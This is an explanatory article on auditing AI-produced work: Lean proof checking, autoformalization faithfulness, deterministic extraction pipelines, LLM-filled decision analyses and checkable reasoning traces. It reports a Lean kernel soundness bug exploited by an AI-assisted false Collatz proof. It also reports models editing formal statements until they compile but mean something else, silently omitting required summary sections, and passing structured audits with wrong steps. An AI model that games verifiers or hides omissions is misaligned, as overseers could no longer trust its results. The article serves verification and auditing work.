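People can trust a mathematical result without reading the reasoning that led to it if software has checked the proof. Lean is a proof assistant and programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs that software can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and says it addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

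A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions or earlier results. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory only the proof's existence matters, not its contents. The kernel gives the same result whether a model reached the proof by luck, by an unwritten calculation or after a thousand failed attempts.

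The statement gets no such protection. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for readers of such claims, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns only positive numbers.

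This slip is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no valid proof, so the model's attempts to prove it would fail. A mistranslation that produces a true statement is more dangerous. If the model wrote conditions that no number can meet, such as both n ≥ 3 and n < 3, the statement would hold trivially and Lean would accept a very short proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that searching for counterexamples exposes false statements but cannot show whether a true statement is the one the author intended.

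The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also explains that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that the statement is the intended one. It recommends the same stricter tool, `comparator`, for checking unreviewed AI-generated proofs and proofs by someone trying to deceive the reader.

Someone who receives a Lean proof also has to compile it, and a large proof may need more memory than their computer has. When Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines exhausted the memory of the author's computer. The author declined to make any claim about the work until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. The recipient can also check which axioms, or unproved assumptions, the proof uses, because a file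 that takes its own conclusion as an axiom would still compile. Another check is whether an independently written kernel accepts the proof.

The Xena post led a small website to ask these questions about its own 26 Lean files. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, six kernels accepted all 26, although two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. The proofs were sound, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. These errors arose when people described the theorems in prose, which the kernels do not check.

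### A bug in the proof checker

Lean's kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Kumar's file exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days after the file was published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after that report.

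The file had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which the file also exploited. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was coincidental but could not rule out that the model had seen the earlier report. A second kernel still makes deception harder, because one file has to get past both programs, but only if the auditor keeps both up to date.

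Lean's developers have since made this kind of rechecking much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. One of those four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and its proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, which protects against faults in con-leche's compiler. An auditor can now check a suspect proof in several ways without asking the model that wrote it.

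### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

This kind of audit faced a very large test on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Outsiders could see little of how the model had reached these results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

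About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, by Xena Project's count. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. The code does not always cover the headline result, and an auditor who checks only that it compiles would miss this. Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

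A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. According to Xena Project, none of the three had Lean code. Attempting a complete formal proof before publication would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the faulty step.

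The withdrawals are weaker evidence of how reliable the other manuscripts are. A single error led to all three withdrawals, and more than half of the collection had no code, so finding such an error there by chance would not be surprising. A further 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results, which no software had checked, "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results in theoretical computer science and nearby fields.

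For the manuscripts with complete formal proofs, the remaining work is to read the formal statements and confirm that they match the original problems. Nobody had yet done this when *On mass-produced math* appeared on October 10. A month later, the Xena post reported that people had still not finished the necessary checks for many of the manuscripts, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

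The amount a person must read varies greatly. One of the October manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. Leech and colleagues therefore see little room for manipulation. A mathematician can check the statement in minutes and rely on the kernel to check the proof.

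Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its statement means, and the Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. If those definitions contain a mistake, Axiom's proof could be valid but prove a slightly different theorem.

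### How often models translate correctly

The same gap between valid and correct formal text appears when models translate ordinary prose. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Beyond Compilation*, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. Models translated the statements into Lean but did not prove them. A translation passed if it compiled and two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

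An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the whole test. Three human reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but failed, and a majority of the reviewers found real errors in 54 of them. So for nearly a quarter of the statements, Lean accepted code with the wrong meaning. This can happen when a model edits its code until the errors stop and ends up validly stating a different theorem. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the additional code that compiled failed the test of meaning.

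Newer models do far better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, 21% of GPT-5.2's own translations passed when it worked without tools, compared with 83% each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Astra and Opus produced 54 translations that compiled but failed, and a further review found real errors in only 4. Most of the others were mistakes by the judge. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it was partly assessing its own work, but the review procedure had earlier agreed well with human reviewers. The judges were also sometimes too lenient. A human expert rejected 3 of 70 translations by the GPT-5.2 agent that both judges had accepted.

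Textbook statements are mostly short and use standard definitions. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested models on statements whose meaning depends on the surrounding material. The models had to match each phrase of the original with its formal counterpart and mark any that differed. Astra did best of eight models, scoring 47.8% on a measure that combines the share of real defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. When a statement had two or more defects, Astra found all of them only 4.5% of the time. A current model may therefore translate standard material well but still check complicated translations poorly.

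Outside mathematics, most of the available results come from older or smaller models. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements into linear temporal logic, a language for stating the order of events, such as that a reset must eventually follow every alarm. Of its formulas, 93.7% were well formed, and 86.2% also passed automatic tests that they were neither impossible to satisfy nor trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. An auditor relying on the automatic tests would therefore have missed most of the wrong formulas. The best general model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, got the meaning right in 15.4% of cases, though current models may well do better.

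The style of the source text also matters. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) found that models accurately translated artificial puzzles with clear logical templates but did much worse on material written by people, where the logical structure is often implicit. Clinical notes and contracts resemble the human-written material. Restricting the format of the model's output helps somewhat. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) builds each formula as a tree of grammatical parts. Across twelve small and medium-sized models, it achieved nearly perfect syntax and improved accuracy of meaning by an average of 30% over the strongest earlier method.

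### Checking the translation

Researchers have started to automate the comparison between the original text and its formal version. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model formalises a rule, translates the formula back into prose and then formalises that prose. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the meaning changed in at least one step. The method needs no reference translation, and rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed.

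However, a round trip can preserve a mistake from the first step. In the drug trial, the model might turn "only if they are over 65" into the reversed rule, describe that formula accurately as "anyone over 65 may join", and formalise the new sentence correctly, so that the two formulas match even though both are wrong. A person who compared the two English sentences would notice the change without reading any logic, so the back-translation is worth storing as a separate artifact.

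*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a fixed procedure to turn reference analyses of the sentence's meaning into formulas, and a solver rather than a model checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to them. The paper argues that comparison with a single correct translation is inherently inaccurate, since a sentence can have more than one legitimate reading. In the clinic, a doctor would have to decide how to read an ambiguous guideline sentence before any solver could help.

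### Microsoft's four-pass pipeline

Another way to reduce translation errors is to give the model less to write. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew and compliance staff. In the first prototype, a model received the whole log and wrote the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, a common data format, but none had content in every required section, because the model dropped some sections without flagging the omission.

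The engineers went through the summary field by field and asked whether each value already existed in the log. Times, entry numbers, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions did, and more than half of the fields were of this kind. Software could copy those. Other fields needed interpretation, such as whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift. The engineers recorded the decision for every field in a registry and built four passes around it:

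1. Software copies the known fields, puts events in chronological order and keeps the original records.
2. The model answers specific questions, such as which section an entry belongs in, and attaches each answer to the number of the log entry.
3. Software builds each record from the original log and adds only the fields that the model was supposed to supply. If the model has also returned a different severity level, the software keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.
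4. The model links the conclusions in the finished summary to the log entries that support them.

In the third pass, the code that fills in copied fields does not read the model's output, so the model cannot alter a time or a severity level. An auditor can confirm this by reading a few lines of code and running a test that compares each copied value with its source.

The new design first raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47% in a test on 15 synthetic logs. The engineers compared the failures with their inputs and found that in every failing case the operator had logged no system conditions. The pipeline had left the corresponding sections empty, so a reader could not tell an uneventful shift from a software fault. They changed the pipeline to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73% and then to 100%. The share stayed at 100% when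 they switched to a different model.

That final figure measures whether every section has content, not whether the model's classifications are right. The engineers describe the fourth pass as the newest and least validated part, and the logs were synthetic. The guarantee for the copied fields is the stronger result because it follows from the design, not the sample.

The clinic could apply the same method. A hospital's registration system normally holds the patient's date of birth, so software could calculate the age of 76 without the model. The earlier stroke might appear only in an old letter, which the model would still have to read. If the model found no record of a stroke, the table should list the documents it had searched, so that a reviewer could check whether it had looked.

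### Wrong inputs and questions with no formal answer

Copying a value exactly also copies any mistake in it. If the registration clerk typed the wrong year of birth, the software would calculate the wrong age every time. In Microsoft's pipeline, an operator assigns the severity level, and a misjudged level would still pass the test that compares it with the source. To find such errors, an auditor needs evidence from outside the pipeline, such as an identity document or the equipment's sensor readings.

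Some questions have no formal answer for a solver to compute, such as the grade of a patient's heart failure when the notes support two readings. *From Hypothesis to Premises* suggests formalising only the passages the model can translate with confidence and leaving the ambiguous ones in ordinary language. This avoids false precision, but the conclusion then rests partly on text the solver has not checked.

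A builder can also turn a judgement into a number. For an elderly patient who often falls, anticoagulants would lower the risk of a stroke but raise the risk of a serious bleed. A program could multiply each risk by a weight, add the results, and recommend whichever option has the lower total. Even if the arithmetic were correct, the recommendation would depend on how much worse the builder considered a stroke than a bleed, and the patient might weigh them differently.

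## Standard decision methods filled in by a model

Weighing a stroke against a bleed takes one numerical judgement, but analysts who study a transport system or a negotiation may need hundreds, which they combine using established methods. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) built a system in which a language model supplies the judgements and ordinary software combines them.

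The system offers three methods. In a sensitivity analysis, the model fills in a matrix of how strongly each factor influences every other, and the software works out which factors drive the rest. The other two methods come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. For these, the model fills in a table of payoffs or a tree of possible moves, and the software finds sets of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own.

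Pehlke and Jansen aim to add "a process layer on top", so that a reader can see which inputs and options the system considered and how it reached its choice. They do not claim to reveal the model's internal computation. Their companion paper uses the term "explainability barrier" for the boundary between the model's own reasoning, which lies below it, and the method's tables and calculations above. Jansen and Pehlke want to move as much of each decision as possible above the barrier, but they concede that the result still depends on the opaque reasoning below.

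That dependence is greater here than in the stroke example. A reviewer can compare an age in the clinic's table with the patient's notes, but usually no document gives the correct strength of an influence.

### Building the influence matrix

The sensitivity analysis follows a method that the biochemist Frederic Vester developed for planners. Vester (2001) argued in *Simulating Complex Systems as Sustainable Organization by Transparent Sensitivity Models* that non-experts distrust simulations that hide their workings behind equations, so his method has nine steps that a layperson can follow. Pehlke and Jansen automate its core and leave out the later steps that simulate scenarios.

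A model first turns the user's description into a definition of the system, with a goal, boundaries and at least five stakeholders. For each stakeholder, a model playing that role proposes three to five variables. Another merges near-duplicates and records which proposals went into each merged variable. A model told to "mimic a stakeholder roundtable" then considers every ordered pair of variables. It returns a sign, showing whether an increase in A raises or lowers B, and a strength:

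- 0: a change in A does not change B.
- 1: a change in A changes B only weakly.
- 2: A has to change a lot to produce a comparable change in B.
- 3: a small change in A causes a large change in B.

### How one number can reverse a conclusion

From this point, software takes over. If a(i,j) is the strength of variable i's influence on variable j, it calculates two totals for each variable:

```
Active sum:   AS(i) = a(i,1) + a(i,2) + ... + a(i,n)
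Passive sum:  PS(i) = a(1,i) + a(2,i) + ... + a(n,i)
```

A variable's active sum is the total of its row in the matrix and measures how strongly it influences the other variables. Its passive sum is the total of its column and measures how strongly the others influence it. The software compares both sums with their averages across all variables and assigns the variable one of four roles.

| Role | Active sum | Passive sum | Interpretation |
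|---|---|---|---|
| Active | above average | average or below | drives other variables |
| Critical | above average | above average | drives others and responds to them |
| Reactive | average or below | above average | mostly reflects changes elsewhere |
| Buffering | average or below | average or below | has little influence either way |

Suppose planners are studying a toll road with three variables: the price of the toll, the demand from drivers, and congestion. A model returns these strengths:

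| Influence of | on price | on demand | on congestion | Active sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Demand | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Congestion | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Passive sum | 1 | 5 | 4 | |

Both averages are 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. Price is therefore active, demand is critical and congestion is reactive. Planners choosing which variable to change to influence the system would start with the price.

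If the model had rated the influence of price on demand as 1 instead of 3, the active sum for price would fall to 2 and the average to about 2.7. Price would then count as buffering, and the planners would look for a different lever. A rating of 2 would have the same effect, because the active sum for price would equal the average. The arithmetic is correct in every version, so an auditor who reruns the software will confirm whichever conclusion the model's rating produced.

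Changing a cell can also change the role of a variable that the cell does not involve. If the influence of price on congestion rises from 1 to 3, the average active sum rises to 4. Demand then changes from critical to reactive, although its own row and column are the same as before.

The software also searches for feedback loops, chains of influence that return to their starting point. A loop with an odd number of negative links dampens change, and a loop with an even number amplifies it. On the toll road, a higher price deters drivers, while higher demand leads the operator to raise the price. That loop has one negative link, so it dampens change. In a longer loop, a higher price eases congestion, lighter traffic attracts drivers, and the extra demand pushes the price up again. This loop has two negative links, so it amplifies change. The software ranks loops partly by the strength of their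 links and partly by how many active or critical variables they contain, so a doubtful strength can affect the ranking in both ways.

### Payoff tables and game trees

For a game in which two players choose at the same time, a model identifies the players, a unit such as profit in dollars, and a plausible range of values. It proposes up to ten strategies for each player and rates every combination for both players, giving up to 100 combinations and 200 payoffs. Software then finds any dominant strategies, which are best whatever the other player does, and any Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It also lists the Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which neither player can do better without making the other worse off.

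When the players take turns, two models play the roles and propose one to three moves at each point, up to a set depth. A third model assigns payoffs to every ending. The software then works backwards from the endings, assuming each player always chooses the move that leads to their own highest payoff.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market where one firm already operates. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the existing firm gets 10. If it enters, the existing firm can share the market, which gives the newcomer 4 and itself 5, or start a price war, which gives the newcomer −2 and itself 3. The existing firm would rather share, so the company should enter. As in the influence matrix, changing one number can reverse the advice. If the model had given the existing firm 6 instead of 3 for the price war, that firm would fight and the company should stay out. However, the system stores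 a short rationale with each outcome's payoffs, so a reviewer could object, for example, that 6 is too high because the firm would be selling at a loss.

Jansen and Pehlke ran this method 60 times on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and compared the paths it selected with a published game-theoretic history. A model labelled 56 of the 60 paths as de-escalation overall, which matches what happened. But the first step agreed with the history in only about half of the runs, and the second in only 29% of the three-step paths and 44% of the four-step paths. The crisis is famous enough that a model's training data would include how it ended, so the matching endings are weak evidence that the trees captured the reasoning.

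### One hundred runs against one human study

The main test used a study by the Swedish Environmental Research Institute of clothing shipments from China to Scandinavia. *A logistic analysis with the Sensitivity Model Prof. Vester* (Wolf, Persson and Jelse, 2012) describes how staff from the companies involved, researchers and other specialists carried out the analysis over about a year. Pehlke and Jansen gave GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, a short description of the same transport route without the study's variables, and ran the analysis 100 times.

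Software measured how similar in meaning the factors in the run were to the human factors, and counted a human factor as found if its similarity to any factor in the run passed a threshold. One broad factor could therefore match several human ones.

| Group of human factors | Average share found | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 55.5% | 23.1% | 80.8% |
| 18 core transport factors | 62.9% | 27.8% | 94.4% |
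| 8 factors internal to the company | 38.8% | 0% | 75% |

The worst run found 6 of the 26 human factors and the best found 21. Some factors appeared in almost every run, such as fuel prices (99%) and competition in the transport market (95%). Pehlke and Jansen attribute the lower score for internal factors to the prompt, which described a transport route and not a company. This is plausible because the internal factors came from separate meetings with managers.

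When a run found a factor the humans had identified, it assigned the same role they had 56.6% of the time on average. Random guessing among four roles would get 25%, so the model's matrices contained real information. But combining this average with the average share of factors found suggests that a typical run found and correctly classified only about 8 of the 26. The role often matters most to planners, who use it to decide where to intervene.

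Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison itself. Wolf and colleagues sorted their variables into seven groups, which someone had to translate into four roles. The comparison also appears to omit some of the original transport variables, because Wolf and colleagues report 26 for the transport system alone, plus a separate set for the company, whereas Pehlke and Jansen count 26 in total.

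The human results were not fixed either. The participants needed part of a two-day workshop and two video meetings to fill in about 650 cells. After seeing the resulting roles, they added and deleted variables and corrected some strengths. Even late in the project, they understood some variables differently. A second group of experts might well have produced different roles. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), two panels of human experts answering the same risk questions differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points in their estimates.

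Pehlke and Jansen similarly argue that variation is inherent in Vester's method and that human workshops would vary too. It is therefore unfair to treat every departure from the Swedish study as an error, but agreement with the study is also limited evidence of accuracy. An organisation that runs the pipeline once cannot tell whether its run resembles the one that found 6 factors or the one that found 21.

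*InsightFlow* (2026) compared causal diagrams that a model drew from 46 mental-health sessions with diagrams by several human annotators. The model's diagrams fell within the range of human variation but were consistently denser, with 29% of the possible links compared with 25% in the human diagrams. Where a clinician might draw a chain from A to B to C, the model often added a direct link from A to C.

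Such shortcuts matter in Vester's method, which counts only direct influences. Wolf and colleagues found that people also struggle to leave out indirect ones. On the toll road, price may reduce congestion only by deterring drivers, which the matrix already records in two other cells. If a reviewer changes the influence of price on congestion from 1 to 0 for that reason, price becomes a buffering variable.

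### A model as the judge

Pehlke and Jansen also had GPT-5 Thinking, a version of the same model, score each analysis out of 100 on eight criteria, including stakeholder coverage and feedback-loop quality. The runs averaged 92.97, and a reconstructed version of the human study scored 93. Pehlke and Jansen conclude that the system reliably reproduced the form of a Vester study.

The scores support that conclusion about form but are weak evidence about content. No run scored below 77, including the one that found only 6 of the 26 human factors. The judge also gave scenario design an average of 11.18 out of 14 points, although the pipeline leaves out Vester's scenario steps. The judge may have credited the plans in the final write-up instead.

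The same family of models wrote and judged the analyses, which raises a further doubt, because a judge may score its own family's work too highly. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of originality that uses a panel of models as judges, checked for this bias by removing the judge from each model's own family. Three of the four models kept their rank and the fourth rose, so the judges had not improved the rankings of models from their own family. But the check could not detect score differences that left the ranking unchanged, and Pehlke and Jansen's comparison of 92.97 with 93 depends on the scores themselves.

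Pehlke and Jansen's evaluation also has no runs in which GPT-5 answered the question directly. They tried the pipeline on Canada's housing shortage, where it identified levers such as public land and faster permits. These resembled a federal programme launched after the model's training data ended. But they note that models asked directly about the shortage already mention zoning and labour, so the resemblance does not show how much the matrix contributed.

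### Question-Option-Criteria analysis

The companion paper tests a simpler method, Question-Option-Criteria analysis. The analyst states a question, lists the options for answering it, and chooses criteria, each with a weight. An option's score is the weighted sum of its ratings on all the criteria. In Jansen and Pehlke's version, models representing different stakeholders propose the options and criteria, then rate each option against the criteria. Software can flag ratings far from the rest and show which criteria most affected the result.

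These ratings are easier to check than influence strengths. A reviewer can compare a low rating for cost with the budget in the proposal and see whether the stakeholders disagreed. The weights are still judgements about what matters.

Jansen and Pehlke applied the method to 102 investment proposals already voted on by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. They tested seven models and gave each a penalty score, adding 1 for every proposal that only the DAO approved and 10 for every proposal that only the model approved. The table shows three of the models and a rule that rejects every proposal.

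| | Same decision as the DAO | Only the DAO approved | Only the model approved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-20b, a small open-weight model | 75 | 0 | 27 | 270 |
| GPT-4-mini | 68 | 14 | 20 | 214 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 46 | 3 | 76 |
| Rejecting every proposal | 32 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

GPT-5 had the lowest cost of the seven models and agreed with the DAO least often. Jansen and Pehlke conclude that more capable models make more cautious, risk-aware decisions. The caution is clear, but the cost measure favors it so heavily that rejecting every proposal would have produced a lower cost than GPT-5's. The DAO's votes also do not establish which proposals deserved funding. The test therefore cannot show whether the visible ratings led to good decisions.

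### Adding reasons and checks to the numbers

Pehlke and Jansen's system prompts the model for "only the integer score and sign" in each cell of the influence matrix, so a reviewer who doubts a score of 3 has no argument to examine. Participants in a workshop can ask one another why they chose a number. Vester described the method as a "Thinking Aid, no Thinking Replacement", but the automated version has the model do the thinking that he left to people.

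A model also writes the final interpretation, which recommends a single best lever. Pehlke and Jansen require every claim in it to rest on the variables, roles, links and loops, but they describe no program that checks this, so the reader has to check it.

The simplest improvement is to store a reason with each number. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) builds causal maps from documents and justifies each link with a quotation. A reviewer can then check whether the document supports the link, although the document may be wrong. A model that fills in a matrix from general knowledge has no source text to quote.

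In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) have one model play five experts who discuss Germany's energy transition and agree on numbers for how 15 factors affect one another. They record the reasons and give each number a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Software then repeats the analysis 10,000 times, varying the numbers at random and the low-confidence ones more, to test which futures still emerge.

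This can show when a conclusion depends on a few uncertain numbers, but the same model supplies the numbers, the reasons and the confidence ratings. If the model is confidently wrong, the variation will be too small to reveal the error. The stated reasons may also be unfaithful, like those in a reasoning trace. The transcripts are also more than 250,000 words long, which would take about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

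A cruder test changes one score at a time by one point and requires no further output from the model. In the toll road example, nine such changes are possible within the 0–3 scale. Seven leave price active. The other two, lowering its influence on demand to 2 or on congestion to 0, make it buffering. A program could run this test on every matrix and direct the reviewer to the cells where a one-point change alters a variable's classification.

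Some methods also check whether the judgements are consistent with one another. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, an analyst compares criteria in pairs. If cost is three times as important as speed, and speed is twice as important as comfort, then cost should be six times as important as comfort. The method measures how far the comparisons depart from this pattern and sets a limit on the departure. Vester's matrix has no such check, because it allows any combination of strengths.

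People often fail the consistency check. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, asked groups of law students to analyse legal questions this way, and discarded 12 of 20 sets of answers as invalid or inconsistent. *Doc2AHP* (2026) warns that adjusting the numbers in a failed matrix until it passes can distort what the expert meant. The system in *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) avoids inconsistency by calculating the comparisons from measured differences in data. Its matrices always pass, so the check can't show whether those differences were the right thing to measure.

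Han and colleagues also tested small and older models with and without the method, a comparison missing from Pehlke and Jansen's evaluation. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3% when a single prompt told it to follow the whole process. Mistral's fell from 68.3% to 43.3% when it worked through the process in three separate steps. With GPT-4o-mini, the three-step version produced the criteria closest to the students' in 40 of 75 cases, compared with 13 for the single prompt, but its final decisions matched the students' 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the single prompt. An auditor who judged the two versions by how sensible their criteria looked would have preferred the one that made less accurate decisions.

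## Reasoning steps written in a fixed format that software can check

Filling in the clinic's table takes judgement, unlike adding up its points. No simple program can decide whether "breathless on the stairs" in a patient's notes counts as heart failure, so a model has to decide, and often the only record of its reasoning is free text. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng et al., 2025) proposes a format between free text and a program. The model writes its reasoning as a list of steps, each with a name from a small fixed vocabulary and its inputs and outputs. The result looks like the log of a Python program, but the model writes every output itself without running any code.

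For the patient in the stroke example, such a trace might look like this:

```
find_rules("CHA2DS2-VASc")
    -> heart_failure, hypertension, age, diabetes,
       earlier_stroke, vascular_disease, sex
apply_rule(heart_failure, "not mentioned")       -> 0
apply_rule(hypertension, "high blood pressure")  -> 1
apply_rule(age, "67")                            -> 1
apply_rule(diabetes, "type 2 diabetes")          -> 1
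apply_rule(vascular_disease, "not mentioned")    -> 0
apply_rule(sex, "male")                          -> 0
add_points(0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)                     -> 3
```

Software can pick out every `apply_rule` step and compare its inputs and outputs, which would be hard to do reliably with prose.

### How a model learns the format

The format grew out of Program Trace Prompting, a method described in *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024). The prompt gave a model a description of each kind of step and a few worked examples, but no code. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible. A step named `sport_for` takes the phrase "scored a touchdown" and returns "American football". Nobody could write ordinary code that handles every such phrase, but a language model can supply the output.

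On new questions, the model never invented a step name, and more than 99% of its steps were well formed. The same prompt can also run a single step by itself. Cohen and Cohen found that steps run this way were more than 90% accurate on average across 16 kinds of step. In the clinic, a reviewer who doubted the heart-failure entry could rerun only that step.

Leng and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to use this format, first by having it imitate example traces and then with reinforcement learning. As with free-text traces, the reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than correct steps, so the steps still need checking.

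### One evaluation step per rule

A structured audit is a query that a person writes to look for a particular fault in the steps. For scores like the clinic's, one such audit requires exactly one evaluation step per rule:

```
rules = the seven factors in the published score
for each rule in rules:
    n = number of apply_rule steps for that rule
    if n is not 1:
        report failure and name the rule
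```

The patient's trace fails because it has no step for an earlier stroke. A reviewer who checks the notes will find the stroke and add two points, which raises the score from 3 to 5. The correct score is 6, but the audit does not reveal the remaining error. The trace's only step for age correctly awards one point for an age of 67.

The audit would also have missed the stroke if the model had written `apply_rule(earlier_stroke, "not mentioned") -> 0`. The audit takes its list of rules from the published score because otherwise a model that also left the stroke out of `find_rules` would pass.

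Leng and colleagues ran the one-step-per-rule audit on medical calculations that apply rules of this kind. It failed 14.0% of the traces. The final answer was correct in 21% of the traces that failed and 47% of those that passed. For every 1,000 traces, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the audit | 29 | 111 | 140 |
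| Passed the audit | 404 | 456 | 860 |

Failing the audit is a useful warning, since 79% of the failed traces had wrong answers, compared with about 57% of all traces. But the audit flagged only about a fifth of the wrong answers, so a clinic that reviewed only the flagged cases would miss the rest. Wrong answers can pass because the audit checks that the model considered each rule once, not that it applied any of them correctly. Leng and colleagues also found that a general-purpose Qwen model could pass the audits while getting individual steps wrong.

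Sometimes the answer is wrong even though every step looks right. Cohen and Cohen call this a non-local error and attribute it to the model learning the wrong procedure from its examples. For example, a clinical model might correctly apply every rule of CHADS2, an older stroke score that CHA2DS2-VASc has replaced. The audit above would catch this because CHADS2 has no rules for sex or vascular disease. But most wrong answers in Cohen and Cohen's analysis involved an error within a particular step, which counting steps does not detect.

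The accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain. The test questions come from MedCalc-Bench, a public set of medical calculations, and *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* notes that later audits found many of its reference answers wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes more than 20 errors in the calculators that produced the answers. One calculator gave 4 points instead of 6 when a blood test fell exactly on a boundary, much like the `> 75` error in the clinic's program. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) treats the original answers as estimates and recomputes them. Some of the 456 answers that passed but were marked wrong may therefore have been right. The gap between 21% and 47% is probably more reliable, unless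 the faulty reference answers are concentrated among the traces that failed.

### Why half of the arithmetic checks failed

For other medical calculations, which use a formula instead of a list of rules, Leng and colleagues audited the traces by redoing their arithmetic. The audit failed 49% of the traces, yet those had almost the same accuracy as the ones that passed.

The explanation is that the audit required exact equality, while the benchmark accepted answers that were close enough. Suppose a model estimates how well a man's kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine. He is 76 years old and weighs 70 kilograms, and his blood creatinine is 1.3 milligrams per decilitre. The usual formula gives:

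```
(140 - 76) × 70 / (72 × 1.3) = 47.863...
```

If the model writes 47.9, the exact audit fails the trace. With a tolerance of 5%, any answer from about 45.5 to 50.3 would count as correct. Failing this audit is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and reviewers who saw it fail half of all traces would soon ignore it.

Allowing for rounding would remove many of these false alarms. But software that can check a calculation exactly can usually also perform it, as the clinic's scoring program does. The fixed format is more useful for steps that need judgement. For those steps, however, a simple query can check only the form, such as whether the step is present and has an output of the right type.

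### Flagging unusual sequences of steps

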